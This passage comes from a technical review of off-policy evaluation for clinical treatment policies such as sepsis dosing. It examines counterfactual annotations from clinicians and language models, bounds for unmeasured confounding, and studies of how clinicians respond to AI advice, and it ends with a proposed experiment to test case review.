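where $c_i^a$ is the recorded outcome if the patient received treatment $a$ and the annotation otherwise. Among patients in state $s$, the average share for treatment $a$ is exactly $\pi_b^+(a\mid s)$. It cancels the denominator and leaves the policy's probability of each treatment multiplied by that treatment's average outcome, which is the policy's value in that state.

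In the example, suppose the mild patient's recorded outcome gets a share of 0.8 and the annotation gets 0.2. The new behaviour policy gives a vasopressor with probability 0.2 in the mild state, so the annotation contributes 0.2 × (1/0.2) × 1 = 1. The severe patient contributes 0, so the average is 1/2. Any split that gives the annotation a share above zero produces the same average.

If every treatment has an outcome or an annotation, the analyst can give them all equal shares. With $K$ treatments, the shares and the new behaviour probabilities are all $1/K$, so they cancel:

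$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s_i)\,c_i^a$$

This version of the estimate no longer uses the clinicians' treatment probabilities, so it avoids the very large weights they can produce. Tang and Wiens prove that its variance is the same as or lower than that of ordinary importance sampling, provided that ordinary importance sampling has adequate overlap and that the annotations are right on average and vary as much as real outcomes do.

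### Forecasting the rest of a stay

For a stay with several decisions, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, the value of the recorded treatment is the reward that followed it plus the estimate already computed for the next step. The value of every other treatment is its annotation, which covers everything that would have followed. The equal-weight version averages these values according to the policy's treatment probabilities.

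The calculation is simpler when the policy picks a single dose at each step. It follows the recorded stay as long as the clinicians' doses match the policy's. At the first mismatch, it uses the annotation for the policy's dose and ignores the rest of the record. Evaluating one policy therefore takes at most one annotation per patient, whereas annotating every alternative for 500 patients, with 25 possible doses at each of 13 steps, would take 156,000.

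But forecasts then replace most of the recorded outcomes. If clinicians match the policy at 70% of steps, as in the earlier example, 99% of thirteen-step stays would contribute a forecast instead of the patient's actual outcome.

The forecast is hard to make. A clinician might reasonably predict a patient's blood pressure an hour after a different dose, but the method requires the expected total reward if the patient received that dose now and the evaluation policy made every later decision. To estimate this, the clinician would have to imagine states that the patient never reached and know what the policy would do in each. The estimates would also apply to only one policy. Tang and Wiens concede that such annotations may be impossible to obtain in practice.

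A more realistic question is how the patient would have done with the different dose now and ordinary care afterwards. For a policy that always picks one dose, the answers estimate the effect of overruling clinicians once, at the first disagreement, and then leaving them in charge. This estimate may be useful, but it will usually understate the benefit or harm of a policy that keeps overruling them.

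Another advantage of this question is that the clinician doesn't need to see the policy to answer it. Tang and Wiens suggest that hiding the policy makes confirmation bias less likely than when experts judge its recommendations directly. But a clinician who has not seen the policy cannot forecast what would happen under it, so avoiding this bias conflicts with asking for such forecasts.

To convert answers that assume ordinary care into the ones the method needs, Tang and Wiens fit a model of how patients respond to treatment. They use it to estimate the difference in value between ordinary care and the policy after each dose, then subtract this difference from the annotation. The method therefore relies again on a transition model, with the faults that clinicians found in simulated patients. The conversion also works only for doses that appear in the data for that state. For other doses,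 where annotations are most needed, they suggest using the annotation uncorrected.

### How much imperfect annotations help

Tang and Wiens tested all this on a sepsis simulator in which the only decision is whether to give a vasopressor. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 stays each and took every annotation from the simulator. They evaluated 26 policies whose true values they knew, on a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival).

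| Annotations | Typical error (root mean square) | Rank correlation with true values | Policies correctly judged better or worse than the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Perfect, added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Perfect, with split weights | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Assuming ordinary care afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| Assuming ordinary care, then converted | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

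The improvement from the more realistic annotations is smaller than it appears in the table. The error of 0.113 without annotations combines two versions of importance sampling, and the better one had an error of 0.079. Compared with that version, unconverted annotations reduced the error only from 0.079 to 0.070, though they ranked the policies better (0.96 compared with 0.87). With unconverted annotations, about a fifth of the policies that were worse than the behaviour policy also appeared to be better than it.

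The one-step estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and every treatment the policy might choose in each state has either outcomes or annotations. The sequential version needs the same conditions, but its annotations must forecast the rest of the stay under the policy. If a treatment has neither outcomes nor annotations, the method counts its reward as zero, as the nearest-neighbour method does when it has no comparable patients left.

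When annotations are wrong on average, their effect on the estimate depends on how much of the information about a treatment comes from them. In the one-step, equal-weight version, the fraction of the error that reaches the estimate is 1 minus the clinicians' probability of giving that treatment. If clinicians give a dose to 5% of similar patients, 95% of any such error about that dose passes into the estimate. Errors about rare treatments therefore pass through almost in full, and they are hard to detect because there are few real outcomes to check the annotations against.

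Random noise matters less because it tends to average out. With every alternative annotated, noise with a standard deviation of 1, half the width of the reward scale, hardly affected the results in the simulator. But with only 10% annotated, noise at the top of the tested range made the estimates worse than using no annotations.

Missing annotations also make the estimate less stable. Suppose two similar patients both received fluids, the policy would give a vasopressor, and a clinician has annotated only one of them. The estimate then counts the annotated patient twice and ignores the other. Tang and Wiens suggest replacing each missing annotation with the average annotation for the same state and treatment, which improved accuracy in the simulator even when annotations were noisy. This method assumes that the unannotated patients resemble the annotated ones, which may be false if clinicians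 decline to annotate the hardest cases.

### Letting real outcomes correct the annotations

Another approach uses annotations only to improve a prediction and then corrects the prediction with recorded outcomes. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, compared three ways of adding annotations to a doubly robust estimator for a single decision. The annotations can go into the fitted reward model, into the importance-weighted correction, or into both. Putting them only in the reward model gives

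$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_i\left[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\Big)\right]$$

where $\hat R^+$ is the reward model fitted to outcomes and annotations together, and $\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)$ is its prediction averaged over the policy's choices. The second term contains only real outcomes. This version stays unbiased even when the annotations are biased, while the other two have the same bias as the estimator of Tang and Wiens.

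Suppose ten of 100 similar patients received a vasopressor, as expected from a 10% treatment rate, and seven of the ten survived. The policy would always give the drug. Optimistic annotations lead the reward model to predict 90% survival. Each treated patient has a weight of 10, so the correction is (10/100) × (7 − 9), or −0.2, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 70%. If the annotations had led the model to predict 50%, the correction would have been +0.2 and the estimate would still be 70%.

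The protection depends on some patients having received the drug. If none of the 100 had, there would be no correction and the estimate would be 90%, whatever the true value. Mandyam and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that clinicians sometimes give every treatment the policy might choose and that the analyst knows the true treatment probabilities. Under those conditions, the annotations can reduce random error but cannot change the estimate on average. They therefore can't provide information about treatments that nobody received, which is what Tang and Wiens wanted them for.

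The researchers tested the estimators with simulated annotations on a simulator of physical activity and a one-step version of the sepsis simulator. The estimator that used annotations only in the reward model was the most robust to biased annotations and to a badly specified reward model. Annotation bias harmed the estimates much more than annotation noise did.

They also used MIMIC-IV records of patients who received intravenous potassium. They estimated the value of the way clinicians dosed patients with kidney disease, using data from patients without it. The reward was 1 if the patient's potassium level was within the normal range two hours later. OpenAI's o1, a language model, predicted the level after doses the patient had not received, and the researchers converted each prediction into a reward. With 100 annotations, the reward-model version had the lowest error of all the methods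 and the Tang and Wiens estimator had the highest.

This test has two weaknesses. The researchers had to estimate the treatment probabilities, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. They also took the policy's true value from the outcomes of patients with kidney disease, who clear potassium less well. A difference between the two groups of patients could look like an error in the estimate or hide a real one.

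For longer stays, *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction to build confidence intervals. A generative model simulates whole stays, and the method uses real stays to adjust for the model's bias. No clinician provides annotations, and the adjustment still needs importance weights for the real stays, which can rest on very few patients.

### Language models as annotators

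Collecting thousands of answers from clinicians would be expensive. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five language models instead: o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its data were MIMIC-IV records of patients outside intensive care, of whom 1,622 received intravenous potassium and 1,187 received a concentrated salt solution to raise their sodium.

Each prompt described the patient's previous four hours, listed the most relevant factors according to a clinical reference work, and gave a dose. The model predicted the potassium or sodium level three hours after the infusion ended. A known formula converted this level into a reward, which was 1 for any value in the normal range and lower for values further from it.

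Dividing the work this way makes the annotator's task much easier than forecasting survival, and a clinician can check a predicted potassium level more easily than a predicted total reward. But the formula determines how much each prediction affects the estimate. A potassium level of 6.5, high enough to endanger the heart, still scores 0.73, and a level of 2.5 scores 0.92. The sodium formula has the same width, although sodium varies over a much larger range, so a level of 130, five below normal, scores 0.14. A modest mistake about sodium can therefore change the estimate far more than a large mistake about potassium.

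The researchers tested the models by asking them to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level after the dose the patient received. The models had to place the level in one of four broad ranges, and their F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. The prompt included the patient's latest reading, and one potassium range ran from 3.2 to 5, so repeating that reading as the prediction might also score well. Mandyam and colleagues don't report how well that would do. The annotations also concern doses that clinicians did not choose for those patients, which the test doesn't cover.

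The researchers split the patients into two groups in three different ways, each time using one group's data to estimate the value of the other group's treatment. Annotations helped most when the groups received very different doses. When the researchers used data from low-dose patients to evaluate high-dose treatment, annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The treatment policies for women and men were nearly the same, and using women's data to evaluate men's treatment gave an error close to zero even without annotations. Annotations from some models did not significantly reduce that error.

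The error stopped falling after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two models' annotations did no better than the best single model. Mandyam and colleagues suggest stopping when the annotations have made all doses about equally common in the data, but this criterion doesn't test whether the annotations are right. Accuracy on recorded doses also failed to identify the best annotator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest scores for potassium, but o1's annotations gave the most accurate value estimates.

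The *APRIL* experiments also leave out the correction that protected the estimates in *CANDOR*. Because the researchers had to estimate both policies, they used only the reward model's predictions. If a language model consistently overestimates the effect of a high dose, recorded outcomes at lower doses cannot remove the error, and more annotations from the same model will repeat it.

### Choosing which cases to annotate

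An analyst with a limited budget has to decide which patients and treatments to ask about. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) choose the annotations that should most reduce the variance of the CANDOR estimator, given each annotator's cost, bias and noise. Their method covers single decisions.

They show that annotations from some sources always help, while others help only up to a certain number, only in large batches or not at all. For a policy that always gives one treatment, their formula implies that a large number of annotations is better than none only if the annotator's average error is smaller than the standard error of the recorded outcomes. For example, if 70% of comparable treated patients survived, the annotator's average error has to be below about 14 percentage points with ten such patients and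 below about 5 with 100.

In a simulated clinical task with four artificial annotators, the method reduced mean squared error by 20.58% compared with using no annotations. In a partly simulated education task, where three language models predicted how quickly students would respond, the method reduced the error by 10.77%. Xiang and colleagues leave human annotators to future work.

Those figures assume that the analyst already knows each annotator's bias and noise. When the researchers estimated these from a pilot sample instead, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. The pilot needed 20 real outcomes for every combination of state and treatment. In the clinical simulation, that came to 10,000 outcomes, ten times the amount of data used to fit the reward model. A hospital with that many outcomes for each rare treatment would have little need for annotations.

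An analyst could instead select cases by influence, to find those that could change the conclusion rather than those that would most reduce the estimate's variance. For a nearest-neighbour estimate, the analyst could start with states where no comparable patients received the policy's treatment, and rank them by how much the value changes between the best and worst answers a clinician could give. Clinicians would then spend their time on the gaps that could most change the estimate, including those that a ranking of recorded transitions can miss.

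### What a reviewer can still check

The usual diagnostics are of little use for judging annotations. In the sepsis simulator, adding annotations raised the effective sample size from 77 to 994 out of 1,000, because the formula counts a forecast as if it were an observed patient. The effective sample size was 994 both when the annotations were perfect and when they assumed the wrong future treatment, although the error was more than five times as large in the second case.

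Influence would not reveal a shared error either. If every forecast is five points too optimistic, the estimate is about five points too high, but no single forecast stands out.

An analyst can show this dependence by reporting how much of the estimate comes from recorded outcomes and how much from annotations, then calculating how wrong the annotations would have to be to remove the claimed benefit. If a policy appears to save three more patients in a hundred and annotations replace the outcomes of 60% of patients, an average error of five percentage points in the annotations would be enough to remove the benefit. Clinicians could then discuss whether an error that large is plausible for the kinds of patient involved.

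When a language model supplies the annotations, the reviewer also can no longer question the person who made the judgment. A clinician can check the notes for details that the state leaves out, such as the lung cancer in the AI Clinician review. A clinician can also refuse to answer, give a range, or object that the alternative dose would have been unsafe. The *APRIL* prompt requires a single number rather than a range, so a very uncertain estimate would look the same as one based on good evidence.

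The prompt calls for a number followed by a written justification, which Mandyam and colleagues say makes the model's reasoning easier to verify. But because the justification comes after the number, it may not describe how the model reached its prediction. Pei and colleagues' warning about treatment rationales applies here too.

Clinicians could audit the model by forecasting outcomes for a random sample of cases before seeing its predictions. The sample should include extra cases with rare doses, where recorded outcomes do the least to correct the model's errors, and the analyst would need to weight the forecasts to account for this oversampling. Any consistent difference between the clinicians' forecasts and the model's predictions could then be used to correct the estimate. This correction would replace the model's bias with the clinicians' own, so the audit is only as reliable as their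 forecasts.

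## Can clinicians tell a real improvement from a false one?

Every kind of review described so far depends on a clinician's judgment. But when a real improvement and a false one produce the same records, even good judgment cannot tell them apart.

### Two hospitals with the same records

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half are mildly ill and half severely ill, but the database doesn't record which. With or without a certain drug, 10% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones die. Clinicians withhold the drug from 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones.

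| | Mild | Severe | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withheld | 400 | 100 | 90 | 18% |
| Drug given | 100 | 400 | 210 | 42% |
| All patients | 500 | 500 | 300 | 30% |

An analyst who sees only treatments and outcomes would conclude that clinicians withhold the drug half the time. To evaluate a policy of always withholding it, the analyst would give each untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimate mortality at 18%. The policy would save nobody, since the drug has no effect, but the estimate suggests it would save 12 patients in a hundred.

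The usual diagnostics show no problem. The weights average exactly 1, the effective sample size is 500, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 21%. Removing an untreated patient who died lowers the estimate by 0.16 percentage points, and removing one who survived raises it by 0.04. Both changes are less than 1% of the estimate, so a 5% threshold flags no patients. A clinician who read some charts anyway would see the outcomes expected for these untreated patients, most of whom recovered and some of whom died.

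Suppose that in a second hospital all 1,000 patients are equally ill, clinicians give the drug at random to half of them, and the drug is harmful. Mortality is 18% without it and 42% with it. The database again contains 500 untreated patients with 90 deaths and 500 treated patients with 210, but this time the same policy would cut mortality from 30% to 18%. Nobody, however experienced, could tell from these records which hospital they came from, and collecting more records of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 18% in both. Pei and colleagues decline to interpret their sepsis estimates as treatment effects or changes in mortality partly because there may be unmeasured factors.

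### What the notes can add

A clinician who reads the notes may know more than the analyst did. In one case, the notes showed that a patient who survived in every simulation had really had lung cancer. If the notes in the first hospital describe how ill each patient was, a reviewer who read 20 random charts from each treatment group would find, on average, 16 severely ill patients among the treated and 4 among the untreated. If staff then coded severity for every patient, untreated mild patients would have a weight of 1.25 and untreated severe ones a weight of 5. The estimated mortality would be 30%, which is correct, but the effective sample size would fall from 500 to 320.

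Choosing charts by influence would hide this difference. It would leave out the treated patients, who have no weight. The most influential patients are the 90 who died untreated, and 50 of them (56%) were severely ill. That is close to the 50% in the whole cohort, so a reviewer who read only these charts would have no reason to suspect that only 20% of all untreated patients were severely ill. The reviewer needs random charts from both treatment groups to look for a missing cause.

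Case review can also expose a fault that affects every patient. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by a standard definition of sepsis (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An influence ranking would not single out any of these patients, because the same definition sets the onset time for all of them.

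Some of the information clinicians use may never reach the notes. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat patients from MIMIC-IV on screen while thinking aloud. Eleven said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help or by using ultrasound. Some also wanted to know how ill the patient looked. If a patient's appearance affects both the dose and the chance of survival but nobody records it, it is an unmeasured confounder that chart review cannot find.

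### How strong a missing cause would have to be

When the missing cause can't be recovered, an analyst can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, do this by limiting how much an unrecorded factor can affect clinicians' choices:

$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid s,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid s,u')}\le\Gamma$$

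Here $s$ is the recorded history, $a$ and $a'$ are two treatments, and $u$ and $u'$ are two values of the unrecorded factor. Among patients with the same recorded history, the odds of choosing one treatment over the other can differ by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. In the first hospital, the odds of withholding the drug are 4 to 1 for mild cases and 1 to 4 for severe ones, so Γ is 16.

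The analyst doesn't know this number but can find the smallest Γ at which the benefit could disappear. The data don't show how the 500 treated patients would have done without the drug. The policy's overall mortality would be 30% if 42% of them died, compared with 18% of the untreated patients. That makes their odds of death 3.3 times as high, so the benefit could disappear once Γ reaches 3.3. If the analyst assumed that Γ was at most 2, the highest possible mortality would be 24%, and the analyst would wrongly certify the improvement. With Γ at 16, mortality could be anywhere from 10% to 48%.

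The threshold is much lower than the true 16 because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor is as closely related to death as the limit allows. Severity is less closely related to death, since half of the severe patients survive.

This lets an evaluator ask clinicians whether something missing from the records could change the chance of withholding the drug from, say, 35% to 64%, which is a more specific question than whether a chart looks ordinary. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions, but they don't test how accurately doctors can answer.

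A cruder bound divides or multiplies each patient's weighted outcome by Γ. With survival coded as 1, this bound no longer shows a benefit in the example once Γ reaches just 1.17. Namkoong and colleagues compared the two bounds on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, with confounding in the first decision about antibiotics and a true Γ of 5. Their tighter bound correctly supported starting antibiotics at any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the cruder bound did so only up to 1.75.

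They also simulated speech therapy for children with autism, with a true Γ of 2. In one version, ordinary off-policy evaluation gave the worse of two treatment plans the higher estimated value, and the bounds showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. In another, the plan really was better, and its advantage held under the bounds up to a Γ of 4.2. The method separated a false improvement from a real one, but the researchers knew how much confounding to allow for because they had simulated it.

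These bounds cover confounding in a single decision. If a hidden factor affects every decision, even a weak effect can build up over a stay. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with patients whose outcome doesn't depend on treatment. Suppose half of them will recover, and at each step clinicians treat 52% of those who will recover and 48% of those who won't, so Γ is about 1.2. Among patients treated at all 13 steps of a stay, 74% recover, so always treating appears to raise the recovery rate from 50% to that level. With a Γ of 2, it appears to raise the rate to 99%.

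Newer methods allow confounding at every step. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the error in the chance of each next state instead of the effect on clinicians' choices. The true probability can be at most Λ times the recorded one and at least 1/Λ times it. The worst-case value is then

$$Q^-(s,a)=r+\gamma\left[\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E\big[V^-(s')\big]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^-_{1/(\Lambda+1)}\big[V^-(s')\big]\right]$$

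where $V^-$ is the worst-case value of the next state under the policy and CVaR is its average over the worst fraction, $1/(\Lambda+1)$, of next states. With Λ at 2, for example, half of the prediction comes from the ordinary average and half from the worst third of next states. In the first hospital, the benefit could disappear at a Λ of 1.67, because true mortality without the drug is 30% and recorded mortality is 18%. Λ and Γ are on different scales, so a reader can't compare thresholds from the two methods directly.

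The bounds are as tight as the data allow, come with confidence intervals, and remain valid, though wider, when the analyst gets some of the fitted quantities wrong. Λ can also vary by state and treatment, so clinicians could ask for a larger allowance where they often act on bedside impressions. However, the method assumes that a new, independent confounder arises at each step. Confounders such as severe illness or cancer persist from one step to the next, so their small effects can build up, as in the 13-step example. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) addresses the related problem of learning a policy with hidden confounders.

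A reassuring result can also be an artefact of the calculation. In the stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, fitted Q-evaluation gave a learned policy an advantage of 0.0101 over physicians, with an E-value of 18.37. One point on the study's seven-level disability scale is worth about 0.17, so the advantage is only about 6% of a point. The high E-value doesn't show that only an enormous confounder could explain this advantage, because it doesn't measure how strong a confounder would have to be. The study calculated it by dividing the advantage by an estimate of its standard error and exponentiating the result, so it rises as the advantage is estimated more precisely, even if the advantage itself stays the same.

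The researchers then changed the reward to measure how much better patients did than a model had predicted from their condition before treatment. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.291). They conclude that patients' initial severity had influenced the estimate through the original reward. But for a fixed policy, subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers the policy's value and the physicians' value by the same amount, so an accurate evaluation would have given the same advantage. The drop suggests that there were errors in the fitted values or that the policy learned from the new reward was different. Repeating an evaluation with such a reward is a useful check that doesn't need a clinician, but it can adjust only for recorded severity.

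### How clinicians respond to AI advice

Most experiments with clinicians have tested how they respond to a policy's recommendations. For a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV and recruited participants from one American hospital system. Each participant treated four patients for whom the AI's advice differed from clinicians' most common treatment. They treated the first patient without advice and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw which measurements had determined the patient's state. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it.

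Participants made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't, a difference of about two decisions out of 24 per condition. Compared with the written recommendation alone, the chart of measurements raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but it didn't increase agreement with the AI. Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, growing familiarity may explain part of the higher rating.

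Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, and three followed it completely in some cases and rejected it in others. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve adjusted it, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying one of them.

This study came closest to showing clinicians a value estimate in its display of scored treatments. One participant asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and decided to follow it. But the score was a model's prediction, which could be based on as few as six recorded uses of that treatment in similar patients. Other participants judged the advice by how well it fit standard care. Eight expected it to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. A reviewer who judges advice this way will reject a real improvement if it departs from current practice and may accept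 a false one that doesn't.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation listing the five measurements that best matched the patient's assigned state. Compared with no advice, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 mL an hour with the AI's dose, 85 with the AI's dose and an explanation, and 70 with other doctors' doses. Only the differences with AI advice were statistically significant. Adding an explanation did not measurably increase the AI's influence, and doctors who rated explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Clinicians'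 own ratings would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a display of influential cases helps them.

Both experiments measure reactions to recommendations. Neither asked clinicians whether to believe an estimate of how many patients a policy would save.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* by including advice they knew to be bad. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and an actor playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six patients. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Because there were twice as many safe recommendations, about 44 of the 107 they would have stopped were safe.

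Physicians were good at recognising extreme doses, but a panel of intensivists had decided which doses counted as unsafe. The experiment therefore measures agreement with clinical opinion. It doesn't show whether physicians could recognise an unusual treatment that saves lives or an ordinary-looking policy whose estimated benefit is false.

The explanations on the AI's screen included three supposedly influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, reports that physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. It found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule one out. Physicians rated the training cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2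 for the explanations overall. This is discouraging, but the physicians were using the cases to judge a single dose from a fictional AI, not whether an estimate rested on sound data.

Clinicians can sometimes improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical-care physicians on six complex decisions of a kind their AI system handled badly. Physicians who saw the system's plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice. Always following the recommendations would have given 31.8%. The researchers think the weak advice led physicians to reconsider their own assessment. Seeing an influential case might similarly lead clinicians to rethink a value estimate, but this experiment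 did not test that.

A single targeted search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which clinicians judged influential cases against a known truth. It may have missed one, especially in a medical journal.

### Agreement and knowing who died

If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one is wrong. High agreement is less informative, because reviewers may agree for a reason that has little to do with the question. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians score 150 discharge summaries from 1 to 5 for the quality of the patient's course. Their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.917 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and their scores were within one point of each other in 99.8% of comparisons.

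However, the scale reserves 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for survivors, and most patients in the full dataset scored 4 or 5. Suppose a fifth of the patients died, and two reviewers each tossed a coin to choose between 1 and 2 for every death and between 4 and 5 for every survivor. Their kappa would still be about 0.85, and their scores would always be within one point. The reported figures therefore provide little evidence about how well clinicians agree once they know whether the patient lived, and no evidence about whether they would agree that a particular transition was representative.

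Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, can also distort a reviewer's judgment. Someone who knows that a patient died may look harder for a charting error or an unusual feature than they would if the patient had gone home. Suppose reviewers rejected nine of the first hospital's 90 untreated deaths as unusual and kept every survivor. The estimated mortality would fall from 18% to 16.5%, making the false improvement look larger. None of the studies discussed here varied what reviewers knew about the outcome, so the size of this bias in case review is unknown.

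The reviewer must see the recorded next state to judge whether it is typical, but could first forecast it from the patient's state and treatment.

Such forecasts may depend more on the patient's condition than on the treatment. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on hourly records from 33,779 patients to predict changes in illness severity over the next 6 to 18 hours. Including the doses clinicians gave hardly improved the predictions, and swapping in doses from other patients made them little worse. The doses were hard to predict from the patient's recorded condition, especially for fluids, so clinicians did not simply give similar patients the same treatment.

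Park and colleagues suggest that the doses varied too little to produce measurable differences in outcome, though they accept that their models may have failed to use the doses properly. If the doses did vary too little, a reviewer could correctly call a transition typical without learning anything about whether the treatment worked. Unpredictable doses are also ambiguous evidence about confounding, because some may reflect doctors' habits, which provide useful comparisons between similar patients, and others may reflect something the doctor saw but did not record.

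### A proposed test of case review

An experiment could measure directly whether case review helps. The design that follows is a proposal.

Researchers would start with a simulator, where they can run each policy and learn its true value. They would prepare several dozen evaluations that all report the same gain, such as five fewer deaths per hundred patients, so that reviewers could not use the size of the gain as a clue. The policy would achieve that gain in half of the evaluations and save nobody in the other half.

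Some of the false improvements would come from false readings in influential records, some from a few lucky survivors with large weights, and some from errors spread thinly over many records. Others would come from an unrecorded cause, which the notes would mention in only some evaluations. The real improvements should also contain charting errors, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting every evaluation in which they find a mistake.

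Causes that appear nowhere in the records would come in matched pairs, like the two hospitals. Reviewers cannot do better than chance on these pairs, so their answers would show whether they recognise when the records can't settle the question. A score well above chance would mean the researchers had accidentally left a clue.

For each evaluation, a reviewer would see perhaps six influential cases and six random ones in mixed order, without knowing which were which or whether removing a case would raise or lower the estimate. The random cases would show how often ordinary cases also look suspicious, which is unknown for the hypotension review because the intensivist saw only flagged transitions.

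Reviewers would forecast each patient's next state before seeing it and would not learn which patients survived. Parts of this blinding have precedents. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a sepsis display that summarises earlier clinicians' actions without showing outcomes, and the Clinician Turing Test proposed in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* would hide the source of each recommendation.

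After reading the cases, each reviewer would give a probability that the improvement is real. The researchers would compare these probabilities with those from clinicians who saw only the statistics, such as the effective sample size, the largest weight and the Γ at which the benefit could disappear, and with those from a formula that combines the same statistics and was fitted on separate simulated evaluations. Another group of clinicians would see the statistics and 12 random cases, to test whether choosing cases by influence helps clinicians judge better than choosing them at random.

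The main results would be the share of false improvements that each group accepted and the share of real ones that it rejected, reported separately for each kind of fault. The researchers could also apply the reviewers' corrections and check whether the estimates moved closer to the true values, a check that was not possible in the hypotension study.

Simulated charts may look artificial, so a second stage would plant errors in real hospital records. Researchers would know which records they had altered but not the policy's true value, so this stage could test only whether reviewers find errors. The researchers would have to check apparent false alarms against the hospital's source documents, because real records also contain errors that nobody planted.

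The experiment would take a lot of clinicians' time. If clinicians were right 70% of the time with the statistics alone and 80% with the cases added, each group would need about 290 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Festor and colleagues allowed seven minutes for each simulated patient. At that rate, reviewing 12 cases would take 84 minutes per judgment, so each group that reviews cases would need about 400 hours. Forty clinicians could do that in ten hours each, but several judgments of the same evaluation would not be fully independent, so each group would need more than 290. A smaller first study could test only whether reviewers reject altered records more often than sound ones.
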